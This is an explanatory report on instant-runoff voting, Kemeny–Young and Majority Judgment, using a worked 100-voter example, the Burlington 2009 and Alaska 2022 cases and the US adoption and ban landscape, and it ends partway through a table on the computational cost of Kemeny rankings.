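# Kemeny–Young and Majority Judgment as alternatives to instant-runoff voting

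## Ranked ballots, graded ballots and the instant-runoff count

Instant-runoff voting (IRV), Kemeny–Young and Majority Judgment are three rules for electing one winner from three or more candidates. Voters rank the candidates in order of preference under IRV and Kemeny–Young, and grade each candidate on a common scale under Majority Judgment. All three are alternatives to plurality voting, the most widely used rule, in which each voter votes for one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins.

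IRV is by far the best known of the three methods. Americans usually call it ranked-choice voting, and it is also known as the Alternative Vote and the Hare rule. McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, date its modern American use to San Francisco in 2004. Minneapolis, Oakland and New York City have since adopted it for some city elections, and Maine and Alaska for statewide ones. It remains contested. In November 2026 Alaskans voted for the second time in two years on whether to repeal it, and 53.52% opposed repeal in the unofficial count that Percival (2026) reported in *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*.

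With two candidates, there is little dispute that the one supported by more than half the voters should win. With three or more, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* points out, "support by more than half" can mean several things, which can lead to different winners.

### Vote splitting

Vote splitting, the best-known fault of plurality voting, occurs when two candidates appeal to much the same voters and divide their votes, so that a third candidate wins who would have lost to one of them head-to-head. *Split Cycle* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) uses the example of Florida in the 2000 presidential election. George W. Bush received 2,912,790 votes, 537 more than Al Gore, and Ralph Nader received 97,488. Holliday and Pacuit think it reasonable to assume that, if Nader had withdrawn, enough of his voters would have chosen Gore to reverse the result.

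A recent case is less clear. *Plurality wins in the 2026 midterms* (Buskey, Otis and Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Republican Kurt Alme won Montana's 2026 Senate race with 48.16% of the vote, against 37.74% for the independent Seth Bodnar and 12.26% for the Democrat Alani Bankhead. *Three Ways to Treat Montana's Vote Splitting Problem* (Vanderklipp, 2026) describes how Bodnar and the Democratic nominee stood to divide a similar base of voters. There was a long effort to get Bankhead to leave the race. Bodnar finished 50,998 votes behind Alme, and Bankhead received 59,950. For Bodnar to win without Bankhead in the race, just over 85% of Bankhead's voters would have had to switch to Bodnar, with the rest staying home. The ballots cannot show whether that many would have switched, because they did not record second choices.

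Vote splitting also changes how people campaign. Buskey and colleagues cite an Axios finding that party-aligned groups spent over $16.5 million in 2026 promoting independent and third-party candidates, in the hope of drawing votes from their main opponents. Vote splitting is common in crowded primaries too. In *Fewest votes wins*, Huang and Otis (2026) counted 125 nominations for Congress and statewide office that year in which the winner had less than half the vote, including two House nominations won with 29%. Both reports come from FairVote, an organisation that campaigns for IRV, and their figures need some care. A winner with 48% may well be the candidate whom most voters prefer to each of the others, but a plurality count can't show whether this is so.

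### Rankings, grades and pairwise counts

IRV, Kemeny–Young and Majority Judgment all ask voters for more than a single favorite. On a ranked ballot, the voter puts the candidates in order of preference. American elections generally let voters rank only some of the candidates, and some voters rank only one. On a graded ballot, the voter gives every candidate a grade from a fixed scale, which in this report is Excellent, Very Good, Good, Fair, Poor and Reject. Two candidates may get the same grade, and a voter who dislikes the whole field can give everyone a low one. Anyone can work out a voter's ranking from the grades, apart from ties, but not the grades from the ranking, because a voter may admire their first choice or merely consider them the least bad candidate.

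Ranked ballots allow a pairwise count for any two candidates, which shows how many voters prefer each one to the other. A candidate who wins a majority against each rival in these counts is the Condorcet winner, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who proposed in 1785 that such a candidate should be elected. A candidate who loses to each rival is the Condorcet loser. Plurality voting can elect the Condorcet loser, as Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda noticed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with 21 voters, of whom eight rank A first, seven rank B first and six rank C first. A wins the plurality count, but the other 13 voters all rank A last, so A loses to both B and C by 13 to 8.

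An election may have no Condorcet winner. Suppose one voter ranks A, B, C, another ranks B, C, A and a third ranks C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is a majority cycle, and it arises even though each voter's ranking is consistent. Whoever wins, two of the three voters would have preferred the same other candidate. Cycles seem to be rare. Tideman (2023), in *Choosing among the Variety of proposed Voting Reforms*, reports on 1,022 artificial elections that another researcher assembled from surveys of German voters, and only one of them lacked a Condorcet winner. A rule that relies on pairwise counts must still specify how to choose a winner in such a case.

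### An election with 100 voters

This invented election is the example for all three rules. The candidates are Ada, Ben and Cleo. The 100 voters fall into four groups, and the table gives each group's ranking, with its grades in brackets.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Ada (Fair) | Cleo (Poor) | Ben (Reject) |
| 35 | Ben (Excellent) | Cleo (Fair) | Ada (Reject) |
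| 15 | Cleo (Excellent) | Ada (Very Good) | Ben (Good) |
| 10 | Cleo (Excellent) | Ben (Good) | Ada (Reject) |

Ada has the largest group of supporters, but they grade her no higher than Fair. Ben's supporters are enthusiastic. Cleo has the fewest first choices, but nobody ranks her last. If each voter could mark only one name and chose their favourite, Ada would win with 40 votes.

### The instant-runoff count

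The Australian Electoral Commission's *How the House of Representatives result is determined* describes how Australia conducts the IRV count for its lower house. Officials count the first choices, and a candidate with more than half of them wins. If nobody has more than half, officials exclude the candidate with the fewest votes and pass each of that candidate's ballots to the next choice marked on it. They repeat this until someone has more than half.

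In the election of 100 voters, a candidate needs 51 votes to win. The first count gives Ada 40, Ben 35 and Cleo 25, so Cleo is eliminated. Of her 25 ballots, 15 have Ada second and 10 have Ben second. The second count is therefore 55 for Ada and 45 for Ben, and Ada wins.

With more candidates, the order can change during the count. In the Tasmanian division of Denison in 2010, the independent Andrew Wilkie began in third place with 13,788 votes, or 21.26%. Labor's Jonathan Jackson led with 23,215, and the Liberal Cameron Simpkins had 14,688. Wilkie passed Simpkins after the two smallest candidates, the second of them a Green, were excluded. Simpkins was excluded next, and 12,525 of his 15,835 ballots went to Wilkie, who beat Jackson by 33,217 to 31,642. A plurality count would have elected Jackson with 35.79%.

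Those two final totals add up to 64,859, the number of valid ballots in the division. Where voters may stop ranking early, the final totals fall short of the number of valid ballots. The Alaska statute on FindLaw requires a majority only of the "active" ballots. A ballot becomes inactive when it ranks no candidate still in the race, gives two candidates the same rank at the point the count has reached, or skips two ranks in a row. (If two candidates tie for last place, officials draw lots to eliminate one.) In Alaska's 2026 House race, 22,715 ballots ranked the eliminated candidate Eric Hafner first, and 11,465 of those named neither finalist, as Hutzler (2026) reported in *Alaska's real spoiler wasn't Dan Sullivan. And he helped the GOP*. The winner's 51.35% was a share of the ballots that remained. Transfers can repair vote splitting only to the extent that voters rank further candidates.

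### How Cleo lost

Nobody in the election of 100 voters stopped early, so missing choices cannot explain the outcome there. The pairwise counts are these:

| Contest | Result | Where the winner's votes come from |
|---|---|---|
| Cleo against Ada | 60 to 40 | 35 + 15 + 10 |
| Cleo against Ben | 65 to 35 | 40 + 15 + 10 |
| Ada against Ben | 55 to 45 | 40 + 15 |

Cleo beats both rivals and is the Condorcet winner. Ben loses to both and is the Condorcet loser, so there is no cycle. The last line of the table matches the final round of the IRV count, the only one of the three contests held under IRV. All 75 voters who put Ada or Ben first ranked Cleo second, but officials never counted those second choices because Cleo had already been eliminated.

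In a centre squeeze such as this, IRV eliminates a candidate who would beat every rival one to one but has few first choices. The name refers to a moderate with a rival on either side, each taking the first choices of one wing. *The center squeeze effect*, from the American advocacy group the Center for Election Science, describes a very similar election, in which about two thirds of voters prefer the centrist to either rival but the centrist is eliminated first. *The Australian Vote* (2025) proves that a Condorcet winner who holds more than a third of the votes at any stage of the count is certain to win. When three or more candidates remain, the lowest can have at most a third of the votes, so a candidate with more than that survives to the last two and then wins the pairwise contest. Cleo would have needed 34 of the 100 votes to be certain of winning this way, and had 25.

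FairVote argues that IRV ensures majority rule and solves the spoiler problem. Ada has a majority of 55 over Ben, but a larger majority of 60 prefers Cleo to Ada. Popular discussion often equates spoilers with vote splitting, which *The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections* (2024) attributes to the two occurring together under plurality voting. IRV deals well with a minor candidate such as Nader, who is eliminated early and whose ballots then pass to the voters' next choices. *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (2022) uses a wider definition, which counts any losing candidate as a spoiler if removing them would change the winner. Ben is a spoiler by that definition. If he had not stood, Cleo would have beaten Ada by 60 to 40, and his 35 supporters would have had their second choice instead of their last. The same thing happened in the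 Alaska election, where Sarah Palin was the spoiler.

IRV does prevent a Condorcet loser from winning, ties aside. As McCune and Wilson (2026) explain in *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?*, a Condorcet loser who reaches the final round faces a single opponent, and loses to any candidate one-on-one. Ben could therefore have finished no higher than second.

### What a count should try to achieve

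On the same 100 ballots, Kemeny–Young elects Cleo and Majority Judgment elects Ben. The three rules therefore give three different winners, one of whom loses both pairwise contests. The numbers were chosen to produce this result, and real elections seldom look like this. In the 1,022 elections drawn from German surveys, IRV and the rules that always elect a Condorcet winner chose differently 26 times, or 2.54% of the time. Some other pairs of rules differed as much as 24% of the time. Tideman warns against dismissing even the small number, because when IRV passes over a Condorcet winner, the IRV winner and the Condorcet winner are likely to be far apart, one a centrist and the other distinctly not. Recounting existing ballots under another rule also leaves out how the choice of rule affects who stands for office, what positions they take, and how often people vote strategically, which Tideman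 says nobody has measured.

There is a case for each of the three winners. Ada has the most first choices and wins the last round. Cleo would beat either opponent in a two-candidate election. Ben has a grade of Good or better from 60 voters, against 25 for Cleo and 15 for Ada. More arithmetic can't settle which of them should win, because each case rests on a different idea of what makes a candidate the right choice. Theorists still disagree, as Borda and Condorcet did, about whether the size of a candidate's pairwise victories should matter or only their number.

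Kemeny–Young and Majority Judgment each choose a winner by making some quantity as small or as large as possible. Kemeny–Young finds the ranking of all the candidates that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters' own rankings, and elects the candidate at the top of it. Majority Judgment, which Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed, elects the candidate with the highest median grade. With either method, one can ask whether the quantity is the right one before asking how to compute it. IRV has no such quantity. The Alaska statute defines the winner as whoever is left after a series of rounds, so the argument for IRV has to rest on the properties of that procedure and on the candidates it has elected in practice.

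## How instant-runoff voting has performed

FairVote bases its case for IRV on the procedure as well as the record. Officials look at the second choice on a ballot only once the first choice is out of the race, so ranking a compromise candidate second can never hurt the favourite. Theorists call this property later-no-harm. Many rules lack it, including approval voting, in which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable and the candidate with the most marks wins. FairVote illustrates the risk with two candidates and 100 voters, 99 of whom like both but prefer the first. If those 99 approve both candidates and the last voter approves only the second, the second wins by 100 to 99. FairVote admits that the example is extreme, but voters do seem to withhold approvals. In the 2021 mayoral primary in St. Louis, which sent two candidates to a runoff, they approved 1.6 candidates on average,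 though some may have liked only one.

FairVote also argues that voters gain little under IRV by ranking insincerely, and Tideman agrees that opportunities to gain this way are very rare in real sets of rankings.

Another advantage of IRV is that it replaces a runoff system's two elections with one. Turnout fell between the primary and the runoff in 240 of the 248 regular primary runoffs for Congress from 1994 to 2020, and the median fall was 37%. IRV also loses voters when every candidate they ranked has been eliminated. By FairVote's own count, the winner's final total exceeded half of the first-round vote in only 41% of IRV races between 2004 and 2020. That is much better than the 13% for federal primary runoffs, but most IRV winners still lacked the majority that the system's supporters often promise.

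A top-two runoff can also eliminate a strong candidate who places third in first choices. Malia Cohen in 2010 and Myrna Melgar in 2020 both won seats on San Francisco's Board of Supervisors from third place, and both were Condorcet winners.

Australia and Ireland have used IRV in national elections for more than a century. By contrast, the only public elections Tideman mentions that used a rule guaranteed to elect the Condorcet winner took place in Marquette, Michigan, in the 1920s.

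### How often the Condorcet winner wins

FairVote had enough ballot data to check 375 single-winner IRV elections in the United States between 2004 and June 2021. The Condorcet winner won 374 of them, all except the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont. Tideman, who also uses FairVote's data, gives 176 out of 177. The totals probably differ because Tideman counts only municipal elections with more than two candidates. Two-candidate races add to the total without testing IRV, because the Condorcet winner is whoever gets more votes.

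Races in which more than half the voters rank one candidate first also do not test whether IRV elects the Condorcet winner, because that candidate beats every rival one to one and wins under plurality, IRV and any Condorcet rule. Foley and Maskin (2025), a law professor and an economist who favour Condorcet voting, report on 185 American elections from 2002 to 2022 in which nobody had such a majority. All but two had a Condorcet winner. Burlington and the Alaska special election of August 2022 both had a Condorcet winner but no first-choice majority, so IRV failed to elect the Condorcet winner in at least two of the 183 elections. That is about 1.1%, four times the rate in FairVote's older count.

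The most recent collection is in *BallotRank* (2026), which covers 538 ranked elections from across the United States and proposes its own Condorcet rule.

| Elections | Number | With a Condorcet winner | Condorcet winner lost under IRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairVote, US, 2004 to June 2021 | 375 | 375 | 1 |
| Tideman, US municipal, more than two candidates | 177 | 177 | 1 |
| Foley and Maskin, US, no first-choice majority, 2002 to 2022 | 185 | 183 | at least 2 |
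| *BallotRank*, US | 538 | 536 | at least 2 |

These sets overlap heavily, so adding them together would double-count much of the data. They also come from elections in which voters and candidates knew IRV would decide the result.

The 1,022 artificial elections that Tideman cites are free of that influence. Chang-Geun Song built them from the Politbarometer, a German opinion survey that asks people to rate politicians with whole numbers. Song turned each person's ratings into a ranking and ran elections on the rankings. IRV and the Condorcet rules produced different winners in 2.54% of these elections. At that rate, in a legislature with 435 single-member seats, the size of the US House, about 11 members would win under IRV but lose under a Condorcet rule.

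The German and American rates may not conflict, even though the German one looks much higher, because two misses in 183 elections are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to nearly 4%. There are also reasons to expect the true rates to differ. Survey respondents were rating well-known politicians, with no campaign and nothing at stake. Most American contests have two dominant parties, which leaves less room for a strong third candidate in the middle.

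Condorcet winners are common because voters' preferences tend to follow a left–right order. Suppose candidates are arranged along a line and each voter likes candidates less the further they are from the voter's favourite on either side. The median voter's favourite then beats any candidate further right, because more than half the electorate has that favourite or one further left, and all of these voters prefer the median voter's favourite. The same holds in the other direction, so the median voter's favourite beats everyone, as Duncan Black proved in 1948. Real ballots fit this pattern imperfectly, but well enough that Foley and Maskin found a Condorcet winner in all 100 state and federal elections in Maine and Alaska that used IRV with three or more candidates.

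*BallotRank* also examined more than 22,000 online polls, which lacked a Condorcet winner far more often than public elections did. The polls that did have one averaged nine options and 33 ballots. Cycles may therefore be more common in the votes of a club or committee than in public elections.

### Burlington, 2009

Three serious candidates ran for mayor of Burlington in 2009. The Republican Kurt Wright led with about 33% of first choices, followed by Bob Kiss, the Progressive mayor, with 29% and the Democrat Andy Montroll with 23%. Most of the rest went to an independent. When only the three leaders remained, Montroll was still last, with about 29%, and was eliminated. Kiss then beat Wright by about 51.5% to 48.5%.

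Montroll was the Condorcet winner. Among voters who ranked one candidate above the other, he led Kiss by about 54% to 46% and Wright by about 56% to 44%. This was a centre squeeze, with Montroll, a Democrat, caught between Kiss, a Progressive, and Wright, a Republican. Burlington repealed IRV the following year but has since reinstated it.

FairVote defends the result on the grounds that a plurality count would have elected Wright, who lost head-to-head to both of the other main candidates, and that a separate runoff would probably also have elected Kiss. It adds that many voters saw Montroll as a weak candidate. This reflects a general objection that Condorcet rules could elect someone who is nobody's first choice and would reward candidates for being merely inoffensive. IRV requires a winner to have both a solid base and broad appeal.

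Pairwise counts cannot determine how much first-choice support a winner should have, which is a matter of judgement. But Montroll did have substantial first-choice support. Nearly a quarter of voters ranked him first, putting him only six percentage points behind the eventual winner.

### Alaska, August 2022

In the special election for Alaska's only US House seat, Mary Peltola, a Democrat, ran against two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. Brookings' *The future of the instant runoff election reform* (2024) gives Peltola 39.7% in the first round, Palin 30.9% and Begich 27.8%. Begich was eliminated, and Peltola beat Palin 51.5% to 48.5%.

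Clelland (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*, used the cast vote record, the state's file of the markings on every ballot, and found that Begich would have beaten either opponent. The pairwise counts are:

| Contest | Result |
|---|---|
| Begich against Peltola | 87,859 to 79,451 |
| Begich against Palin | 101,217 to 63,618 |
| Peltola against Palin | 91,266 to 86,026 |

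Begich had 53,810 first choices, 5,163 fewer than Palin. Of Palin's 58,973 supporters, 34,049 ranked Begich second, but officials never counted those second choices because Palin reached the final. If 2,582 of those voters had put Begich first instead, Palin would have been eliminated and Begich would have beaten Peltola. FairVote is right that a second choice cannot hurt a first choice, but here these voters' sincere first choices helped to elect Peltola, the candidate they liked least. The election also produced a no-show paradox, in which some voters would have got a better result by not voting.

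Plurality voting would have done no better on these ballots, since Peltola led from the start. Clelland estimates that Peltola would probably have won under approval voting as well. Begich would almost certainly have won under STAR voting, in which voters score the candidates and the winner is whichever of the two with the highest totals more voters prefer.

Nearly 30% of the ballots ranked only one of the three candidates. Each pairwise result therefore counts only the voters who expressed a preference between those two candidates, and it might have changed if everyone had ranked all three. Begich led Peltola by about five percentage points in their pairwise comparison.

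### Does IRV keep candidates away from the centre?

Tideman accepts that electing the Condorcet winner 176 times in 177 may be good enough. But he argues that anyone who thinks the Condorcet winner ought to win may as well use a rule that always elects one, particularly since the rare misses tend to put a non-centrist in office instead of a centrist. In Burlington and Alaska the centrist did lose, but it is less clear how far the winners were from the centre. Brookings describes Peltola as a moderate Democrat who campaigned across party lines, and counts her win as a success for IRV. Two elections are also too few to show how far from the centre such winners typically are.

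Tideman reports Robbie Robinette's argument that IRV also influences the positions candidates take. Because IRV will eliminate a Condorcet winner who has few first choices, the centre is a risky position. A candidate may do better slightly to one side of it, where they and a rival on the other side can leave anyone in the middle with too few first choices to avoid elimination. If Robinette is right, counts of past ballots understate the problem, because a centrist who never stood for election cannot appear in them as a defeated Condorcet winner.

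A simple model shows how instant-runoff voting could eliminate a centrist who would beat either rival head-to-head. Suppose voters are spread evenly along a line from 0 on the left to 100 on the right, and each prefers the nearest candidate. With candidates at 30, 50 and 70, the one at 50 gets only the voters between 40 and 60. The centrist is eliminated first, with 20% of first choices against 40% for each rival, but would beat either of them 60% to 40% in a two-way race.

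The centrist is squeezed out only if the outer candidates stay fairly close to the middle. If they stand at 10 and 90, the centrist gets 40% of first choices, survives and wins the last round by 70 to 30. When the outer candidates are equally far from the middle, the centrist wins if that distance is more than about 33 points. The two finalists also have a reason to compete for the middle. If the candidate at 30 moves to 35, they beat the candidate at 70 by 52.5 to 47.5 instead of tying. In this model, a centrist can lose under IRV, but candidates also do worse if they move too far towards the extremes. Real voters are not spread evenly, and it is harder for a centrist to survive when more of them are on the two wings.

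Foley and Maskin go further than Robinette, arguing that centrist candidates cannot win under plurality, runoffs or IRV in many American states because their electorates are so polarised. That is too strong as a general claim about IRV. In Alaska's 2022 Senate election, Lisa Murkowski, a Republican whom several Democrats endorsed, began with 43.4% against 42.6% for Kelly Tshibaka, whom Donald Trump backed. Murkowski won 53.7% to 46.3% after transfers from the Democrat in third place. Brookings cites this and a few similar victories to argue that IRV helps moderates.

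Murkowski was never at risk of a centre squeeze, however, because a candidate with 43% of first choices cannot finish last of three. Alaska had also replaced party primaries with a single primary open to all, from which four candidates advance, so Murkowski did not have to beat Tshibaka in a Republican primary. That change may have mattered more than the ranked ballot. The Alaskan results show that a moderate with a large base can win under IRV, but one with a smaller base can lose, as Begich did.

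### Adoption, repeal and bans

Ten American cities used IRV or a related ranked method in 2016, according to *A big night for ranked choice voting* (Sumpter, 2026). By March 2026, FairVote counted 49 jurisdictions that used ranked ballots or had voted to use them. The 49 are Maine and Alaska, 36 cities, three counties, one state that ranks candidates only in special elections, and six states and a city that give ranked ballots only to military and overseas voters in runoffs.

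More states now ban ranked-choice voting than use it. The table follows Skinner's *Map shows where each state stands on ranked choice voting* (Newsweek, 29 October 2026). Skinner lists the remaining 15 states as having no law on the subject.

| Region | Used at state level | Allowed locally or for particular elections | Banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast | Maine | Massachusetts, New York, Vermont | None |
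| Midwest | None | Illinois, Minnesota | Indiana, Iowa, Kansas, Missouri, North Dakota, Ohio, South Dakota |
| South | None | Delaware, Maryland, Virginia | Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Mississippi, Oklahoma, Tennessee, West Virginia |
| West | Alaska, Hawaii (some elections only) | California, Colorado, New Mexico, Oregon, Washington | Idaho, Montana, Wyoming |

Cities have adopted ranked-choice voting much more readily than states. The FairVote press release *Ranked Choice Voting Continues Momentum on Election Day 2026* (Mantell, 2026) reports that it was on course to win 36 of its last 38 city ballot measures. Longmont, Colorado, adopted it in November 2026, and Honolulu voted against it on the same day, according to *Ranked Choice Voting Leads in Longmont, Colorado and Irvine, California* (Winger, 2026). *Irvine On Track To Get New Voting Method For City Council Elections*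 (Hicks, 2026) reports that Irvine, California, was on course to use it for council elections from 2028.

Statewide proposals to adopt IRV did badly in 2024. Colorado rejected theirs by 53.5% to 46.5%, Idaho by 70% to 30%, and Nevada by 53% to 47%, two years after Nevadans had supported it. All three measures also included a new primary open to all candidates, so the votes were not on IRV alone. In exit polls that Brookings cites, 46% of opponents in Colorado and 62% in Nevada gave confusion as an important reason for voting no. Many also thought that IRV violated the principle of one person, one vote. The centre squeeze does not appear among the leading reasons in any of the three states. Any alternative that is harder to explain than IRV would face the same objection about confusion.

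Alaska has kept its system after repeal votes in 2024 and 2026. The 2024 measure failed by 743 votes after a recount, and the 2026 measure was behind by 18,655 votes in the unofficial count of 13 November that Percival reported. The 2026 measure would also have brought back party primaries and repealed some campaign disclosure rules, as Bohrer (2026) noted in *Alaska voters reject ballot measure seeking to repeal open primaries*. President Trump supported repeal, and Elon Musk was among its donors.

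Ranked ballots did not change the winner of Alaska's most prominent race that year. Peltola won the Senate seat with 50.14% of the vote to the incumbent Dan Sullivan's 45.78%, according to the certified results in the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Alaska Division of Elections certifies 2026 election results* (2026). Because Peltola received more than half of the first choices, she would also have won under plurality voting or any Condorcet rule.

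## Finding the Kemeny–Young ranking

An IRV count removes candidates one at a time, whereas Kemeny–Young compares complete rankings of the candidates. The mathematician John Kemeny proposed the method in 1959. The economist Peyton Young later traced the idea to Condorcet and gave statistical and axiomatic arguments for it.

### Distance, disagreement and support

Two rankings disagree on a pair of candidates if they put the two in opposite orders. The number of such pairs is the Kendall tau distance, named after the statistician Maurice Kendall. For two rankings r and s,

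d(r, s) = the number of pairs of candidates that r and s order differently.

The rankings Ada > Cleo > Ben and Cleo > Ada > Ben differ only on Ada and Cleo, so the distance between them is 1. Ada > Cleo > Ben and Ben > Cleo > Ada differ on all three pairs, so their distance is 3. With m candidates there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so that is the greatest possible distance. As Faliszewski, Sornat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores*, the distance is also the number of swaps of neighbouring candidates needed to turn one ranking into the other.

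If the n voters submit the rankings v₁, v₂, …, vₙ, the total disagreement of a proposed ranking r is

D(r) = d(r, v₁) + d(r, v₂) + … + d(r, vₙ).

The Kemeny–Young ranking is the r with the smallest D(r), and the candidate at the top of it wins the election.

Counting agreements is usually easier than counting disagreements. Let N(a, b) be the number of voters who prefer a to b. A ranking's support, a term from *Optimal Group Decisions* (Young 1994), is the sum of N(a, b) over every pair in which the ranking puts a above b. Each voter either agrees or disagrees with the ranking on each pair, so with n voters and m candidates, support and disagreement add up to n × m(m − 1)/2 for every ranking. The ranking with the least disagreement is therefore also the one with the most support.

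This also means that officials can find the result from the table of pairwise counts alone, without the individual ballots. They can build this table by adding up the tables from separate precincts.

### Counting the election of 100 voters

In the invented election, Cleo beats Ada 60 to 40 and Ben 65 to 35, and Ada beats Ben 55 to 45. Three candidates can be ranked in six ways, and each ranking's score is the sum of three of these numbers, one from each pair of candidates.

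| Ranking | Pairwise votes in agreement | Support | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleo, Ada, Ben | 60 + 65 + 55 | 180 | 120 |
| Cleo, Ben, Ada | 65 + 60 + 45 | 170 | 130 |
| Ada, Cleo, Ben | 40 + 55 + 65 | 160 | 140 |
| Ben, Cleo, Ada | 35 + 45 + 60 | 140 | 160 |
| Ada, Ben, Cleo | 55 + 40 + 35 | 130 | 170 |
| Ben, Ada, Cleo | 45 + 35 + 40 | 120 | 180 |

The best ranking is Cleo, Ada, Ben, so Cleo wins. Counting disagreements ballot by ballot gives the same total. The 40 voters who ranked Ada, Cleo, Ben each disagree with this ranking on one pair, the 35 who ranked Ben, Cleo, Ada each disagree on two, the 15 who ranked Cleo, Ada, Ben agree completely, and the last ten each disagree on one. The sum is 40 + 70 + 0 + 10 = 120 disagreements.

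Every ranking of these candidates has at least 120 disagreements. However a ranking orders a pair, it disagrees with at least the minority on that pair, and the three minorities here are 40, 35 and 45. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, uses this to restate the problem. A ranking's total disagreements equal the sum of the minorities plus the margin of each majority it overrules. The ranking Cleo, Ben, Ada overrules only the majority for Ada over Ben, whose margin is 10, so it has 130 disagreements.

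If the majorities contain no cycles or exact ties, the Kemeny–Young ranking is the one that agrees with all of them, so no search is needed. A Condorcet winner always comes first, even when there is a cycle among lower-ranked candidates. If a ranking placed the Condorcet winner lower, swapping them with the candidate directly above would reduce its disagreement with the ballots, since a majority prefers the new order and the swap affects no other pair. Nearly all the American elections that Foley and Maskin examined had a Condorcet winner, so in those the pairwise table would have been enough to identify the Kemeny–Young winner.

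### Breaking a cycle

Condorcet's example of a cycle has 60 voters. In Young's version, they are judging three ways to cut crime: hiring more police (a), longer prison sentences (b) and training for former prisoners (c). The majorities are 33 to 27 for a over b, 42 to 18 for b over c, and 35 to 25 for c over a.

| Ranking | Support out of 180 |
|---|---|
| b, c, a | 104 |
| a, b, c | 100 |
| b, a, c | 94 |
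| c, a, b | 86 |
| c, b, a | 80 |
| a, c, b | 76 |

Longer sentences win, even though a majority prefers more police to longer sentences. A ranking that respected all three majorities would have a support of 33 + 42 + 35 = 110, but every possible ranking overrules at least one of them. Overruling the majority for a over b lowers the support by 6 votes, overruling c over a lowers it by 10, and overruling b over c lowers it by 24. The smallest reduction comes from overruling a over b, which leaves a support of 104. With three candidates in a cycle, Kemeny–Young always breaks the cycle at its weakest majority.

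Young thinks that Condorcet became confused about the case of more than three candidates and did not reach the right answer. An obvious extension, reversing majorities one at a time, weakest first, until no cycle remains, can give the wrong answer, as Young shows in an example with four candidates and 25 voters.

| Majority | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| c over d | 18 to 7 | 11 |
| a over d | 17 to 8 | 9 |
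| b over c | 16 to 9 | 7 |
| a over c | 15 to 10 | 5 |
| d over b | 14 to 11 | 3 |
| b over a | 13 to 12 | 1 |

The weakest majority is the one for b over a. Reversing it leaves a cycle, because b beats c, c beats d and d beats b. Also reversing the next weakest, d over b, gives the ranking a, b, c, d, with a support of 89. But every cycle in the table includes d's victory over b, so reversing that majority alone is enough, and it gives the ranking b, a, c, d, with a support of 90. The first reversal was unnecessary and changed the winner from b to a. With four or more candidates, then, the majorities to overrule have to be chosen together, not one at a time.

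### Ties and incomplete ballots

Two or more rankings can tie for the most support. In the earlier three-voter cycle among A, B and C, each voter's own ranking has a support of 5 out of 9, and the method cannot choose among the candidates. Ties are also common with only a few voters. Madarasi (2026) notes in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* that, with two voters, any ranking ties for the most support if it orders each pair they agree on the same way they do.

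Tied rankings do not affect who wins if they all put the same candidate first. In *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, Elkind and Shah score each candidate by the smallest disagreement of any ranking that puts that candidate first. The lowest score wins, and candidates who share it tie. In the election of 100 voters, Cleo wins with a score of 120, while Ada scores 140 and Ben 160.

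*Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules* (Phung and Hamel, 2025) gives an example with four voters and eight numbered candidates in which eight rankings tie with 35 disagreements each. Candidate 2 comes first in six of them and candidate 3 in the other two, but this does not make 2 the winner. The voters split two to two between candidates 2 and 3, and 2 comes first in more rankings only because 3 can go in any of four places without changing the total. A program searching for a best ranking may stop at the first one it finds, so officials should compute each candidate's score separately before declaring a winner. The rules also need a tie-break, such as drawing lots, that everyone knows before the vote.

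Kemeny's distance also covers ballots that let voters give two candidates the same rank. In *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets* (Romano, Coraggio and colleagues, 2026), a pair that is tied in one ranking and ordered in the other counts half as much as a pair in opposite orders. A ballot that ranks Ada and Ben equally therefore adds half a disagreement whichever of them finishes higher, so officials can leave it out of the count for that pair. Some other methods for combining rankings with ties count a pair tied in only one ranking as a full disagreement.

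The result can also contain equal ranks. Suppose one voter prefers a to b and two rank them equal. Ranking a first gives a total of 1, half a disagreement with each of the two voters who ranked them equal, while a tie gives a total of only a half, from the voter who prefers a. A single-winner election should therefore allow only results without ties, and then a wins by one vote to none. If all the ballots are strict, this restriction doesn't raise the lowest possible total. Any group of candidates tied in the result can be put in some order or in its reverse. Compared with the tie, these two orders change the total by equal and opposite amounts, so at least one of them is as good as the tie.

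Candidates whom a voter leaves off the ballot are a bigger problem. Romano and colleagues describe three conventions. The strictest counts a pair only if the voter ranked both candidates. The second puts all unranked candidates in a tie for last. The third counts every ranked candidate as preferred to every unranked one, but records nothing about pairs of unranked candidates. If the final ranking cannot contain ties, the second and third conventions elect the same candidate, because a tie on a ballot adds the same penalty whichever of the two candidates the final ranking puts first.

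The strict convention can produce a different winner. Suppose that Ada's 40 supporters in the election of 100 voters had listed only Ada. If unranked candidates count as lower than ranked ones, Ada still beats Ben by 55 to 45 and loses to Cleo by 60 to 40. But Ben now beats Cleo by 35 to 25, because Ada's supporters no longer express their preference for Cleo over Ben. This creates a cycle, and the rankings Cleo > Ada > Ben and Ben > Cleo > Ada tie for the highest support, at 140. Under the strict convention, the 40 ballots add nothing to any pairwise count, so Ben beats Ada by 45 to 15 and Cleo by 35 to 25, and wins.

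Romano and colleagues recommend the strict convention for cases such as films, where people rank only what they have watched. The convention makes little sense in a public election, where someone who votes only for Ada presumably prefers Ada to the others. But neither of the other conventions can supply the second choices these voters did not give.

### How hard is the computation?

With m candidates there are m! possible rankings, that is, m × (m − 1) × … × 1. The table compares this with the number of pairs and the number of subsets of the candidates. The number of subsets matters for one of the faster methods.

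| Candidates | Pairs | Subsets | Rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 120 |
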